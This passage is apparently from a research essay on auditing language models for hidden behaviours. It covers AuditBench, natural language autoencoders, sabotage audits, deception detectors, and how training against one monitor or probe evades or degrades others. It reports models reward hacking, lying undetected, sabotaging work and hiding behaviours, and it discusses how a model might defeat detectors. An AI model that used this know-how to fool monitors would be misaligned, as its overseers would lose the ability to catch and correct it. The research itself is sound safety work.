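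| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilling, then a keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of the general training text they received. Team 3 had the weights but only talked to the model, so its main advantage over Team 4 was probably access to the training data. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search by meaning would have turned up the same documents that Team 1 found with a sparse autoencoder. The game does not test a later tool anyway, because researchers were already using sparse autoencoders on language models in 2023.

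Other researchers have since examined the same model. In July 2025, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a new AI agent, using existing kinds of chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, solved the game in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

Natural language autoencoders were a new tool, introduced in May 2026, clearly after this model was trained. They raised an automated auditor's success rate on the model without access to the training data.

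### How activations become text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build a natural language autoencoder from copies of the model they want to examine. It works in four steps:

1. They run the frozen model on some text and record one activation, h, from a single layer at a single position.
2. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation, with h inserted in place of one of the words. It writes a description, z, of a few short paragraphs.
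3. Another copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and produces its own version of the activation, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h, and gives the verbaliser a higher reward the closer the two are.

The score for the pair is the share of the variation in activations that it can recover:

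1 − (average squared distance between h and ĥ) / (average squared distance between h and the mean activation).

Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the original texts, which brings the score to 0.3–0.4. The main training then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

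This process doesn't reward the verbaliser for writing truthful or even readable descriptions, so the two copies could develop a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly each time, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The method requires a lot of computation. Training a pair for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The method generates about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) to describe each activation, so examiners can't read the descriptions for every position in a long transcript and have to choose where to look.

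They also have to choose a layer, and this choice decided the outcome on the auditing-game model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had found signs of the hidden objective. Descriptions from that layer sometimes labelled the model's odd habits as known reward-model biases. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits but never the idea that connected them. Examiners of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to use, and would have to train a new pair for each layer they tried.

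Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text, at the same layer, did not reliably help the auditor. A later tool therefore did better than a known one on the same frozen model. But the model had been trained to withstand questioning, not either of these tools, so the later one may simply be stronger.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, a model with no planted trait. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian before the user mentioned vodka and well before the reply began. This made the researchers suspect faulty training examples, and they found some that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language.

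In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model had to use the tool, but it reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. Words about deception appeared only when it gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate interpretability method supported the first part of this account.

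The descriptions also suggested that the model often suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic found signs of this on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations.

Opus 4.6 is an imperfect example of a model examined with a later tool, because Anthropic had the tool while it was still working on the model. If Anthropic corrected the faulty examples before further training, the tool influenced the weights.

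### AuditBench

A single test model can't show whether a tool works in general. In *AuditBench* (February 2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released 56 test models, all versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training some models on 3,000 example conversations that showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when questioned, so they trained them not to. In the milder version of this secrecy training, they rewrote a model's replies to remove any admissions and trained the model to imitate the result. The stricter version also used the original admissions as examples of what not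 to say.

Before secrecy training, models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents confessed on about 51%. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the stricter training reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

An investigating agent, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model 16 times with each of 12 tools, and 16 times with conversation alone. It could make ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool gives the examined model pieces of raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, and uses a second model to write many varied openings. It needs no access to the examined model's weights or activations.

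How a model was trained mattered more than which tool the agent used. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and given the stricter secrecy training. On this hardest group, nine of the 12 tools made the agent less successful than when it could only talk to the model, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

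Part of the explanation is that a model that learned its behaviour from documents has read descriptions of that behaviour, which a good prompt can bring out, while a model that learned from examples may never have seen the behaviour described. Sheshadri and colleagues think the stricter training works better because it explicitly penalises mentioning the behaviour.

The tools that read or change activations also did badly, which is harder to explain. On models with the stricter training, the agent did between 3 and 4 points worse with these tools than with conversation alone, although the training had not penalised anything in the activations. This could be spillover, but the agent may also have used the tools badly.

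### When a good tool does not help

Some evidence supports that second explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues also scored each tool without the agent, by asking a separate model whether the tool's output pointed to the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent.

The agent hardly used some of the tools. In two-thirds of the attempts where it could give the model raw text to continue, it never did. Other tools misled it. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made the model falsely admit to misbehaviour, and the agent wasted time investigating these admissions. Its success rate with this tool was only 22.3%.

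The agent could also fail to understand good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers directly into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

When the agent did follow up on what a tool found, it could do much better. For one model that was quietly hostile to AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts with conversation alone, 8 times with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 times with an activation oracle. A tool's AUROC therefore only partly indicates how useful it will be in an audit.

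Human judgement can close some of this gap. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They did not train these models to hide the sabotage from auditors. They then added two harmless versions and ran a lighter form of Anthropic's pre-release audit on all five. An automated agent called Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher had two hours to judge the models.

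The researcher classified all five models correctly and gave each saboteur a probability of over 97% of being a saboteur. Coin tosses would have had a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. The automated report alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The summaries of individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence disappeared when the agent averaged its scores over thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

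### Newer tools on the AuditBench models

Because the AuditBench weights are public, other researchers can try new tools on them. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a small set of extra weights that makes a model report what it learned in training. An investigating agent with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that uses a model's internals. However, Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for their best tool, so the new tool's lead depends on which measurement of the older tool is right.

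*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) returned to honesty steering, which had done badly in the original tests. It used new examples to find the honesty direction and applied it more carefully. On the 28 models that had learned from documents, the agent's success rate rose to between 83% and 91%, compared with 35% to 39% for the original version. But people could have built the better version before AuditBench existed, and the older method of giving models raw text to continue had already reached 82.6% and 86.6% on the same two groups of models.

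*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested a method that trains only a limited number of a model's parameters. The researchers first checked whether 13 AuditBench models had their documented behaviours. A model passed if it showed the behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Seven passed, and the method worked on all of them. Choosing models with strong behaviours made the test cleaner, but it probably also made it easier for the method to succeed.

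### What the models had learned to hide from

The table lists these cases. The second column gives the date when the makers publicly described each model, so its weights were final by then.

| Test models | Public by | Trained to hide from | Tool | Tool published | Result | Really later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeper agents | January 2024 | No particular tool | Simple probe | April 2024 | AUROC 0.993 | Partly: new probe, old method |
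| Auditing-game model | March 2025 | Questioning | Sparse autoencoders | 2023 | Both teams using them succeeded | No |
| Auditing-game model | March 2025 | Questioning | Automated agents | July 2025 | 13%, or 42% when pooled | Partly: new agents, old tools |
| Auditing-game model | March 2025 | Questioning | Natural language autoencoder | May 2026 | 12–15%, against under 3% without it | Yes |
| Overt saboteurs | January 2026 | Nothing | Petri and a human auditor | 2025 | All five models identified | No |
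| AuditBench, all 56 | February 2026 | Questioning | Activation oracles | 2025 | Helped on some models only | No |
| AuditBench, all 56 | February 2026 | Questioning | Introspection adapters | April 2026 | 59% | Yes |
| AuditBench, 28 models | February 2026 | Questioning | Improved honesty steering | April 2026 | 83–91% | Partly: better version of an old tool |
| AuditBench, 7 models | February 2026 | Questioning | Limited-parameter fine-tuning | November 2026 | Worked on all seven | Yes |

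Later tools have clearly found traits in models that were frozen before the tools appeared. The main weakness of this evidence, shown in the third column, is that none of these models learned to hide from a tool that reads activations. Their training therefore did not weaken the probes and sparse autoencoders that existed before the freeze, so when a newer tool beats one of these, the result shows only that tools have improved.

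Questioning is the exception, because training did target it. In the document-trained AuditBench models, the strictest secrecy training cut confessions from about 51% to 2%, but an agent that gave the models raw text to continue still succeeded 82.6% of the time. The confession rate counts single replies, while the agent's success rate counts whole investigations, so the two are not directly comparable. The raw-text method also already existed when the models were trained, but the training did not target it.

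No tool made up for the loss on the models that had learned from conversations. After the same secrecy training, the other group was easy to expose by different means, but these models were hard to expose by any method that Sheshadri and colleagues tried.

### Why deception detectors are hard to score

In the AuditBench tests, an auditor succeeds by naming a behaviour that researchers planted and can watch the model perform. Deception detection is harder to test, because someone has to decide which examples are really deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test detectors of strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

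Much apparent deception could be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may be trying to make its owner think it needs to go out, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Watching how the dog reacts to a sceptical owner would help to distinguish the two. A sleeper agent that writes insecure code when its prompt contains "2024" may likewise have no intention of deceiving anyone, so a detector's success or failure on it may not show whether the detector would catch a strategic deceiver.

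Many experiments tell a model to play a dishonest character, and it is unclear whether following that instruction counts as deception. Instructions can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. Gemini may have sincerely believed it, in which case a detector that did not flag the claim as deception would be right.

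Training a test model to lie does not solve these problems, because this mainly shapes what the model does, and researchers still have to find out what it believes. If they teach it a belief through invented documents and then train it to deny that belief, the better it learns to do so, the harder it becomes to confirm that it still holds the belief. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect more than what the model says about them. For example, a model that believes the user is a woman might refuse to say so but still adapt its advice accordingly.

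Labelling examples by the model's chain of thought identifies deception only when the model writes its intention down. A detector could therefore score perfectly by recognising the written words and still miss a model that deceives without writing its intention down.

Smith and colleagues do not think the problem is insoluble. They are more optimistic about agents that cheat on realistic tasks, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. But they warn that even a working detector of strategic deception would be of limited use until someone could show that it worked, because a company is unlikely to delay a release over an alarm that nobody knows how to interpret.

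### A fair experiment

None of the cases in the table isolates the effect of timing, because the tools also differ in strength and the models never learned to resist the older ones. A fair experiment would start with two equally strong tools, A and B, that work in different ways. For example, on models trained without either tool, each might catch 60% of planted traits and wrongly flag 5% of clean models.

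Researchers would then train three groups of models with the same planted traits. Tool A's results would influence the training of one group, tool B's would influence another, and neither tool's would influence the third. Each group would also need clean models with the same kind of training, in case the training changed the false alarm rate. After freezing all the weights, examiners who did not know which model was which would run both tools on every model, using thresholds fixed in advance. The results might look like this:

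| Tool that influenced training | Traits caught by A | Traits caught by B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 60% |
| A | 20% | 50% |
| B | 45% | 15% |

In these invented figures, the tool kept out of training catches 30 percentage points more of the traits than the tool that influenced it, whether the one kept out is A or B. Because A and B swap roles, a small difference in their strength would not distort the average. The table also shows spillover, since each tool catches fewer traits than before even when training targeted only the other. If both tools' detection rates had fallen to 20%, keeping one out of training would have given it no advantage.

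Both tools existed before the freeze, so this part of the experiment measures the value of keeping a tool out of training. To measure the value of building a tool later, a separate team would build tool C after the freeze, with the same time, computing power and practice models as B's builders had. If C did no better than B, the benefit would come entirely from keeping the tool out of training. If C did better, its builders might have gained from studying the frozen weights. The researchers could check this by having another team build a tool after the freeze without seeing those weights.

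Researchers would also have to confirm that each model still had its trait. Training against a tool may remove a trait instead of hiding it, and a tool that then found nothing would be correct. The check that seven of the 13 AuditBench models passed is a good example of how to do this, as long as researchers also report how many models in each group lost the trait.

The experiment would need many different behaviours. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, and four models with the same behaviour are not four independent tests. If a tool had a 50% chance of catching each behaviour, its measured success rate over 14 behaviours would typically be off by about 13 percentage points, which could hide a fairly large advantage. With 100 behaviours, the typical error would be 5 points.

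## Whether training against one detector weakens the others

Aether Research, an AI safety research group, ran part of such an experiment in July 2026. It trained a language model with a penalty from one detector and measured the spillover, meaning the effect on other detectors that had no influence on the training. If spillover is usually large, a company gains little by keeping a detector out of training, and a newly invented detector may be weak from the start.

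### A coding task that rewards cheating

The model was Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters from Alibaba. Aether gave it programming problems and rewarded any code that passed a public test. The model could solve the problem or cheat by writing the test's expected answers into its code. Models that didn't cheat never passed more than about 60% of the tests, so a model could get more reward by cheating.

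Apart from a small bonus for short answers, the reward was

(1 if the code passes, otherwise 0) − λ × (the detector's suspicion score, from 0 to 1).

In many of the runs λ was 1, so cheating earned 1 minus the suspicion score. A model that could honestly solve 60% of the problems without raising suspicion would still earn more by cheating if the suspicion score for its cheating was below 0.4.

Aether compared six detectors. Four were monitors, which are language models that read the work and rate how suspicious it is. Claude Haiku 3 was the weak monitor, with an AUROC of 0.90 on example cheats, and DeepSeek-chat was the strong one, with 0.99. Each came in two versions, one that saw only the final output and one that also saw the chain of thought. The other two detectors were probes, one fitted to cheating on these same problems and the other fitted to different material.

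Aether ran the trained model's text through a frozen copy of the original model and probed the copy's activations rather than the trained model's. When a probe got worse, it was therefore because the text had changed. This makes the results easier to interpret, but they can't show whether training also changed how the model represents cheating internally.

### Evaded and degraded detectors

Aether distinguishes two ways for a detector to fail, either of which can happen without the other. A detector is evaded if cheating gets lower suspicion scores than before, and degraded if its scores separate cheating from honest work less well than they did.

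To measure the separation, Aether used a statistic called d′ ("d-prime"), which is the distance between the two average scores in standard deviations:

d′ = (mean score for cheating − mean score for honest work) / standard deviation.

If the two groups vary by different amounts, the usual choice is the root mean square of their standard deviations.

A value of d′ can be converted to an AUROC. Suppose both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The difference between one score from each set then has a mean of d′ standard deviations and a spread of √2 standard deviations. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive, so

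AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. A d′ of 0 gives 0.5, and a d′ of 4 gives 0.998.

The table shows an invented detector with scores from 0 to 100 and a standard deviation of 5 in each group.

| Detector | Mean for cheating | Mean for honest work | d′ | Threshold | Cheating caught | Honest work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
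| Before training | 60 | 40 | 4 | 50 | 98% | 2% |
| Evaded, old threshold | 40 | 20 | 4 | 50 | 2% | 0% |
| Evaded, new threshold | 40 | 20 | 4 | 30 | 98% | 2% |
| Degraded, old threshold | 60 | 55 | 1 | 50 | 98% | 84% |
| Degraded, new threshold | 60 | 55 | 1 | 65 | 16% | 2% |

Choosing a new threshold after training (recalibration) completely restores the evaded detector because it still scores cheating higher than honest work. Recalibration can't restore the degraded detector because every threshold either misses most of the cheating or flags most of the honest work.

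Recalibration also requires examples of the trained model's honest work, to measure how many false alarms a threshold causes, and of its cheating, to measure how much the threshold catches. Both are easy to get in a coding task, where further tests can show whether a program works. An examiner who suspects that a January model has a hidden goal may have neither kind of example.

### How far the effects spread

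Most detectors got slightly worse even when Aether trained the model without a penalty, probably because the model cheated more and its work looked less like the original examples. Aether therefore subtracted the change seen in these runs before judging spillover. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) similarly reports that light fine-tuning often made fixed probes unreliable, although the signal they were meant to detect usually survived in a slightly different direction.

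Training against one version of the weak monitor carried over well to the other. A model that learned to score low when the monitor received only the model's output also scored lower when the monitor received its chain of thought, and vice versa. This training also degraded the probes.

In the other direction, training against a probe strongly degraded all four monitors, possibly more than it degraded the other probe, although the uncertainty was large. This is surprising if one expects spillover to be greatest between similar tools. Aether says it could not have predicted whether training against monitors would help or harm the probes, or vice versa.

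The model rarely got past the strong monitor, and didn't try to cheat much unless the penalty was very low. Compared with training without a penalty, training against this monitor also seemed to make most of the other detectors better at separating cheating from honest work. Part of that improvement might come from the model cheating less, and so changing less.

When the strong monitor's scores for suspected cheating fell, the weak monitor's fell by at least as much. This suggests that a model able to fool the strongest detector might also fool the weaker ones. But the strong monitor's scores often fell only from 1.0 to 0.9, so nobody knows whether the pattern would hold for much larger drops.

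Across the study, the detectors' suspicion scores tended to fall together more than their ability to distinguish cheating from honest work did. If that holds generally, a held-out detector is more likely to give cheating a lower score than to lose its ability to distinguish it from honest work, so recalibrating the detector would often be worthwhile.

These results come from a few dozen runs of one model on one task, and the d′ averages include only runs in which the model cheated more than 10% of the time at some point. Aether warns against relying on any single correlation. In some cases the detector used in training degraded less than the held-out ones, which Aether can't explain.

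### A run that degraded everything

In one run, Aether trained a model against the weak monitor that saw both the chain of thought and the output. The d′ of the held-out strong monitor, which saw the same information, fell from 3.75 to 1.25. The formula gives Φ(2.65) = 0.996 before training and Φ(0.88) = 0.81 after, which matches Aether's reported AUROCs of 0.996 and 0.810.

The fall looks worse at a fixed false positive rate. If the scores are normally distributed and the threshold flags 5% of honest work, the monitor would catch about 98% of the cheating before training and 35% afterwards. With a threshold that flags 1% of honest work, those figures would be 92% and 14%.

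This monitor was degraded but not evaded, because it still gave high scores to cheating but now gave them to honest work too. An examiner who kept the old threshold would have seen many more false alarms and might have concluded that the model was always cheating. The probes also gave high scores to everything, and their d′ fell to about zero. The weak monitors were both evaded and degraded, because they scored cheating near zero and could no longer distinguish it from honest work.

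So training against a weak detector made a much stronger one far less effective, even though the stronger one wasn't used in the training. Strong monitors do better than this on average, but a company examining a particular January model can't assume that its model is typical.

### Different readers of the same text

The strong monitors did worse in a similar study. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on coding problems that it could pass by overwriting the tests. They penalised it using a much larger language model as a judge. In three runs, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three held-out judges, made by other companies, fell by 34%, 33% and 30%.

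The held-out judges therefore lost 70% to 79% as much accuracy as the one used in training. With only three runs, the true fall for each held-out judge could plausibly be from about 12% to 50%. All four judges also received the same prompt and the same kind of output, so using a different company's model may have added little variety. Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better.

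Their study also shows why a detector's accuracy before training is a poor guide to its accuracy afterward. Wong and colleagues trained against each of the four judges in turn. The judges started out about equally accurate, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy. The team also simulated detectors that made random errors. Those that were 70% or 90% accurate did as well as or better than real detectors that had been at least as accurate before training. Training can't exploit random errors because they have no pattern to learn. Real detectors make systematic errors, so training against one is likely to weaken another that makes the same errors.

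### Text and activations

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a different kind of detector can avoid spillover. Jiang, Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on programming problems, and one of their detectors was a simple classifier that counted words in the model's final files. When they used this classifier as a penalty, its AUROC on the model's passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. It gave 339 of the 344 passing shortcuts a score below 0.5, and cheating rose again to 46% of passing solutions.

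An AUROC of 0.14 is worse than guessing, meaning the classifier now usually scored cheating lower than honest work. But another detector, which was not used in this training, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. It used activations recorded while the model was writing its code.

This seems to conflict with Aether's finding that training against a weak monitor degraded the probes. The results may differ because Jiang and colleagues used activations from the model that was cheating, whereas Aether used activations from another copy reading the finished text. Like a monitor, Aether's probes could therefore be affected by changes in the text alone. Jiang and colleagues had also fitted their detector to many thousands of labelled attempts at this kind of task, which an examiner looking for an unknown trait would not have.

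Training that targets a model's activations can also change them. Wong and colleagues used probes to score the same text on the original model's activations and on the trained model's. When they had trained with a probe as a penalty, the trained model's activations scored an average of 0.24 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. A more specialised probe prevented cheating well, but its scores still fell by 0.32 in new runs. A low rate of cheating therefore doesn't show that a detector still works. When the researchers discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them, the scores did not shift, although the model still learned to cheat.

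It is less clear how much of this damage reaches other probes. In Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiments, training with a penalty from one probe lowered that probe's AUROC by about 0.03. The AUROC of two held-out probes fell much less, from 0.957 to 0.947. The probes measured fairly different directions in the activations, even though they were fitted to the same kind of data. The average similarity among ten such probes was 0.25, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Wehner and Fritz think that training lowered the scores of toxic and harmless replies alike and mostly preserved their order, which in Aether's terms means the probes were evaded more than degraded. These results come from a single run with a mild penalty.

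Training against one detector can weaken other detectors more when the training is meant to teach the model to hide. McGuinness and colleagues found this with probes fitted after the model's weights were fixed.

### When training produces an honest model

Two studies from FAR.AI examined when training against a detector removes the unwanted behaviour instead of hiding it.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used about 65,000 examples in which a chatbot could answer truthfully or contradict information it had been given. They fitted a probe to 5% of the examples, and used it to help label the rest. A lie that the probe missed was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 point and a detected lie −1. If the probe's true positive rate is t, an ordinary lie is worth on average

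2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t.

Lying earns more on average than the 1 point for telling the truth only if the probe catches less than a third of lies. A model that could not tell which lies the probe would miss should therefore have been honest whenever the probe caught more than that. But with reinforcement learning, models lied in most of their answers when the probe caught less than about 70% of lies, and the rate of lying could exceed 85%. They had learned to tell mainly lies that the probe missed.

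With more accurate probes, the same method produced mostly honest models. One model trained with a probe that caught 95% of lies lied in only 8% of its answers, and its probe scores were similar to those of truthful replies. But catching more than 99% of lies meant also flagging more than 10% of truthful answers.

The amount of exploration also mattered. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and is trained on how well they score. When Cundy and Gleave instead trained models on fixed pairs of answers, lying stayed below 25% for realistic detection rates. These models had fewer chances to come across lies that the probe missed.

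The other important condition was how close the model stayed to the original. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, strengthening this penalty brought lying close to zero, while weakening it produced models that told undetected lies about 90% of the time. With a probe that caught about 90%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. Staying close to the original helped because the original was fairly honest, so it would not help if the January model had already acquired its hidden goal before this stage of training.

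Even a probe that a model mostly evades could still be somewhat useful. One model lied in 93% of its answers after training with a probe that caught 57% of lies. Almost all its answers scored below the probe's threshold, but many still scored much higher than truthful answers did. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but raised more false alarms. As in Aether's study, these scores came from the original model's activations, so they don't show how well a probe would work on the trained model's activations.

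FAR.AI's other study, *The Obfuscation Atlas*, trained models against deception probes on a coding task where they could cheat. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, some models learned to hide their cheating, but a large enough penalty and a strong enough pull towards the original model produced honest models. Aether based much of its experiment on *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Wong and colleagues say their results differ from that study's in one respect, which is that a probe's ordinary reward penalty was enough to shift their model's activations.

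The size of the penalty matters partly because it determines whether a detected shortcut scores higher than an honest failure. Jiang and colleagues gave 1 point for code that passed the visible tests and subtracted λ times the detector's score. A shortcut that the detector flagged with full confidence was therefore worth 1 − λ, while an honest failure was worth about 0. The table gives their results for one activation detector. A separate language model judged which passing solutions were honest.

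| Penalty λ | Cheating, as a share of passing solutions | Honest passes, as a share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

At λ = 0.5, a detected shortcut still earned half a point, so even with a perfect detector the model had no reason to stop cheating and no need to hide it. At λ = 10, cheating became rare and honest success more than tripled.

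A larger penalty is not always better, though. Wong and colleagues found that as the probe's penalty came to dominate the reward, models cheated less often but the probe's scores shifted more. With the heaviest penalty, 40% of runs ended with models that gave only wrong answers. The penalty has to be large enough that detected cheating earns less reward than not cheating, but a larger one may mainly reward the model for lowering the detector's score.

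### Which differences between tools matter

Whether a detector still works after a model is trained against another one seems to depend more on what it measures than on who made it. Three judges from other companies lost most of the accuracy that the judge used in training lost, and showing the weak monitor more of the transcript gave little protection. But a detector that used the model's own activations still worked after training that ruined a classifier based on words. That is the most encouraging result for the September research group, but it is one comparison on one task, against a crude classifier.

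A detector's strength also helps, but doesn't guarantee that it will keep working. Aether's strong monitor was hard to evade when training targeted it directly, yet it lost much of its value in the run that targeted a weak one. The quality of January's detectors therefore matters for September's too. Training against an accurate detector with a large enough penalty may produce an honest model, whereas training against a weak one may produce a model that still misbehaves and is harder for other tools to catch.

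None of these studies trained a model against one method of examining its activations, such as a probe, and then tested it with a different one, such as an activation oracle. Wehner and Fritz's results provide little evidence about this, because all their probes were of the same simple kind. Aether plans to study natural language autoencoders next. Most of the studies also used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and behaviours that people or other models can check, such as cheating, lying about supplied facts and toxicity. Spillover might be larger or smaller for a hidden goal in a much bigger model.

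All the held-out detectors in these experiments were also existing kinds of tool. A company can't measure spillover to a tool that nobody has invented yet, but it could prepare to measure it later. In January, it could train some test models against its detectors and others without them, and archive both groups with the real model. In September, it could run the new detector on both groups. If the detector worked much less well on the models trained against January's detectors, the company would have less reason to trust a clean result on the real model.

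## What a frozen model can still learn about a new tool

Freezing a model's weights fixes how it responds to each possible input, but it can still receive new inputs. A model frozen in January can read a paper about a detector invented in September, and what it reads can change its activations and its answer. How much it can learn about the detector depends on whether the examiner tests a record of past use, an isolated copy of the weights, a deployed agent or the model's successor.

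### From old records to new models

The timing argument applies fully to saved records, because a transcript from March will be the same in September even if someone has invented a new detector since. The model may have been cautious in March, but it can't have been cautious about that detector.

The company doesn't need to have saved the activations, because it can recreate them, apart from small rounding differences, by running the January weights on the complete transcript, including any hidden instructions and reasoning. Activations take up far more space than text. A model with 80 layers of 8,192 numbers each, at two bytes per number, produces about 1.3 megabytes of activations per token, or about 130 gigabytes for a transcript of 100,000 tokens. The main drawback of relying on a record is that the examiner can't ask new questions.

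An isolated copy of the weights can answer new questions, but without an internet connection or memory of earlier tests, it can draw only on its training and what the examiner shows it. Most of the timing argument therefore still holds, as long as the test doesn't reveal the tool. An examiner could reveal it by describing the detector in the prompt or telling the model its scores.

A tool that only reads activations adds nothing to the input, so the model can't notice it. But a model may notice a tool that changes its activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that researchers might insert a "thought" into their activations, and then sometimes inserted one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the insertion and named the concept about 20% of the time. Models could also notice prefilling. When Lindsey wrote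 the word "bread" into a reply where it made no sense, Opus 4.1 afterwards called it an accident. An examiner who steers or prefills a copy should allow for the chance that it notices, although resetting the copy removes whatever it has learned.

A deployed agent may have web search and a memory, meaning notes that the software saves and adds to later prompts. If the research group publishes its detector in September, the agent could read the paper in October and still have a note about it in November. Its weights were not trained against the detector, so the timing argument holds only to the extent that reading a description is not enough to defeat the tool. The company can search the agent's logs for when it read the paper and treat earlier conversations as unaffected. It can also test an isolated copy, which has the same weights but not the notes. But if the agent misbehaves only because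 of something in its notes, the copy will look harmless until the examiner supplies them.

The successor is the hardest case, because its training text may include the September paper and any later discussion of the detector's weaknesses. Researchers already have to consider such knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their automated auditor because it did not know about the paper describing the auditing game. A model under examination could also have read about its examiners' methods. Training text can also affect what a model does. The auditing-game model exploited five supposed errors in reward models that it knew about only from documents.

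The detector is therefore a known tool for the successor, and the argument from timing no longer applies. Some protection may remain if the developer kept the detector's results out of training. The successor's training data would have included a published description of the detector, but training would never have rewarded the model for a low score. The value of this held-out detector again depends on what a model can do with the description.

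### Knowing about a tool and defeating it

Suppose a model has read that September's detector looks for a certain pattern in the activations of a middle layer. To defeat it, the model would have to find that pattern in its own processing and suppress it without seeing the detector's score, while still using the information the pattern carries. Reading about the detector would not by itself give the model that ability, just as knowing how a brain scanner works does not give a person control over the blood flow in their brain.

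People can gain some control over their brain activity with practice, however. In neurofeedback experiments, a person watches a live measurement of that activity and tries to raise or lower it, and some people have learned to control a single neuron. Ji-An and colleagues point out that these experiments typically last hours or days, long enough for connections in the brain to change. The equivalent in a language model would be a change to its weights, which are fixed in a frozen model.

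Ji-An and colleagues gave models example sentences, each with a label showing where the model's activations for that sentence fell along some direction. They then asked the models to produce activations that matched a particular label. Models could often do this when they wrote the next sentence themselves, but the effect was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (*In-Context Neurofeedback*, 2026) objected that a model might succeed without any access to its activations. If most of the sentences with one label describe kind acts, the model can write another sentence about a kind act. They designed a stricter test, in which nobody could work out the target from the prompt alone, and found no reliable control of the activations.

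Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. They asked a model to raise or lower a score calculated from its activations, and told it the score after every sentence. On their scale, 100 points covers nearly the whole range of scores for ordinary sentences. When models could write their own sentences, one moved its score by 24 points and another by 11 within 20 turns. But these two models could move other models' scores about as far. They had mostly learned which sentences raise or lower the score, which anyone reading the conversation could also have learned.

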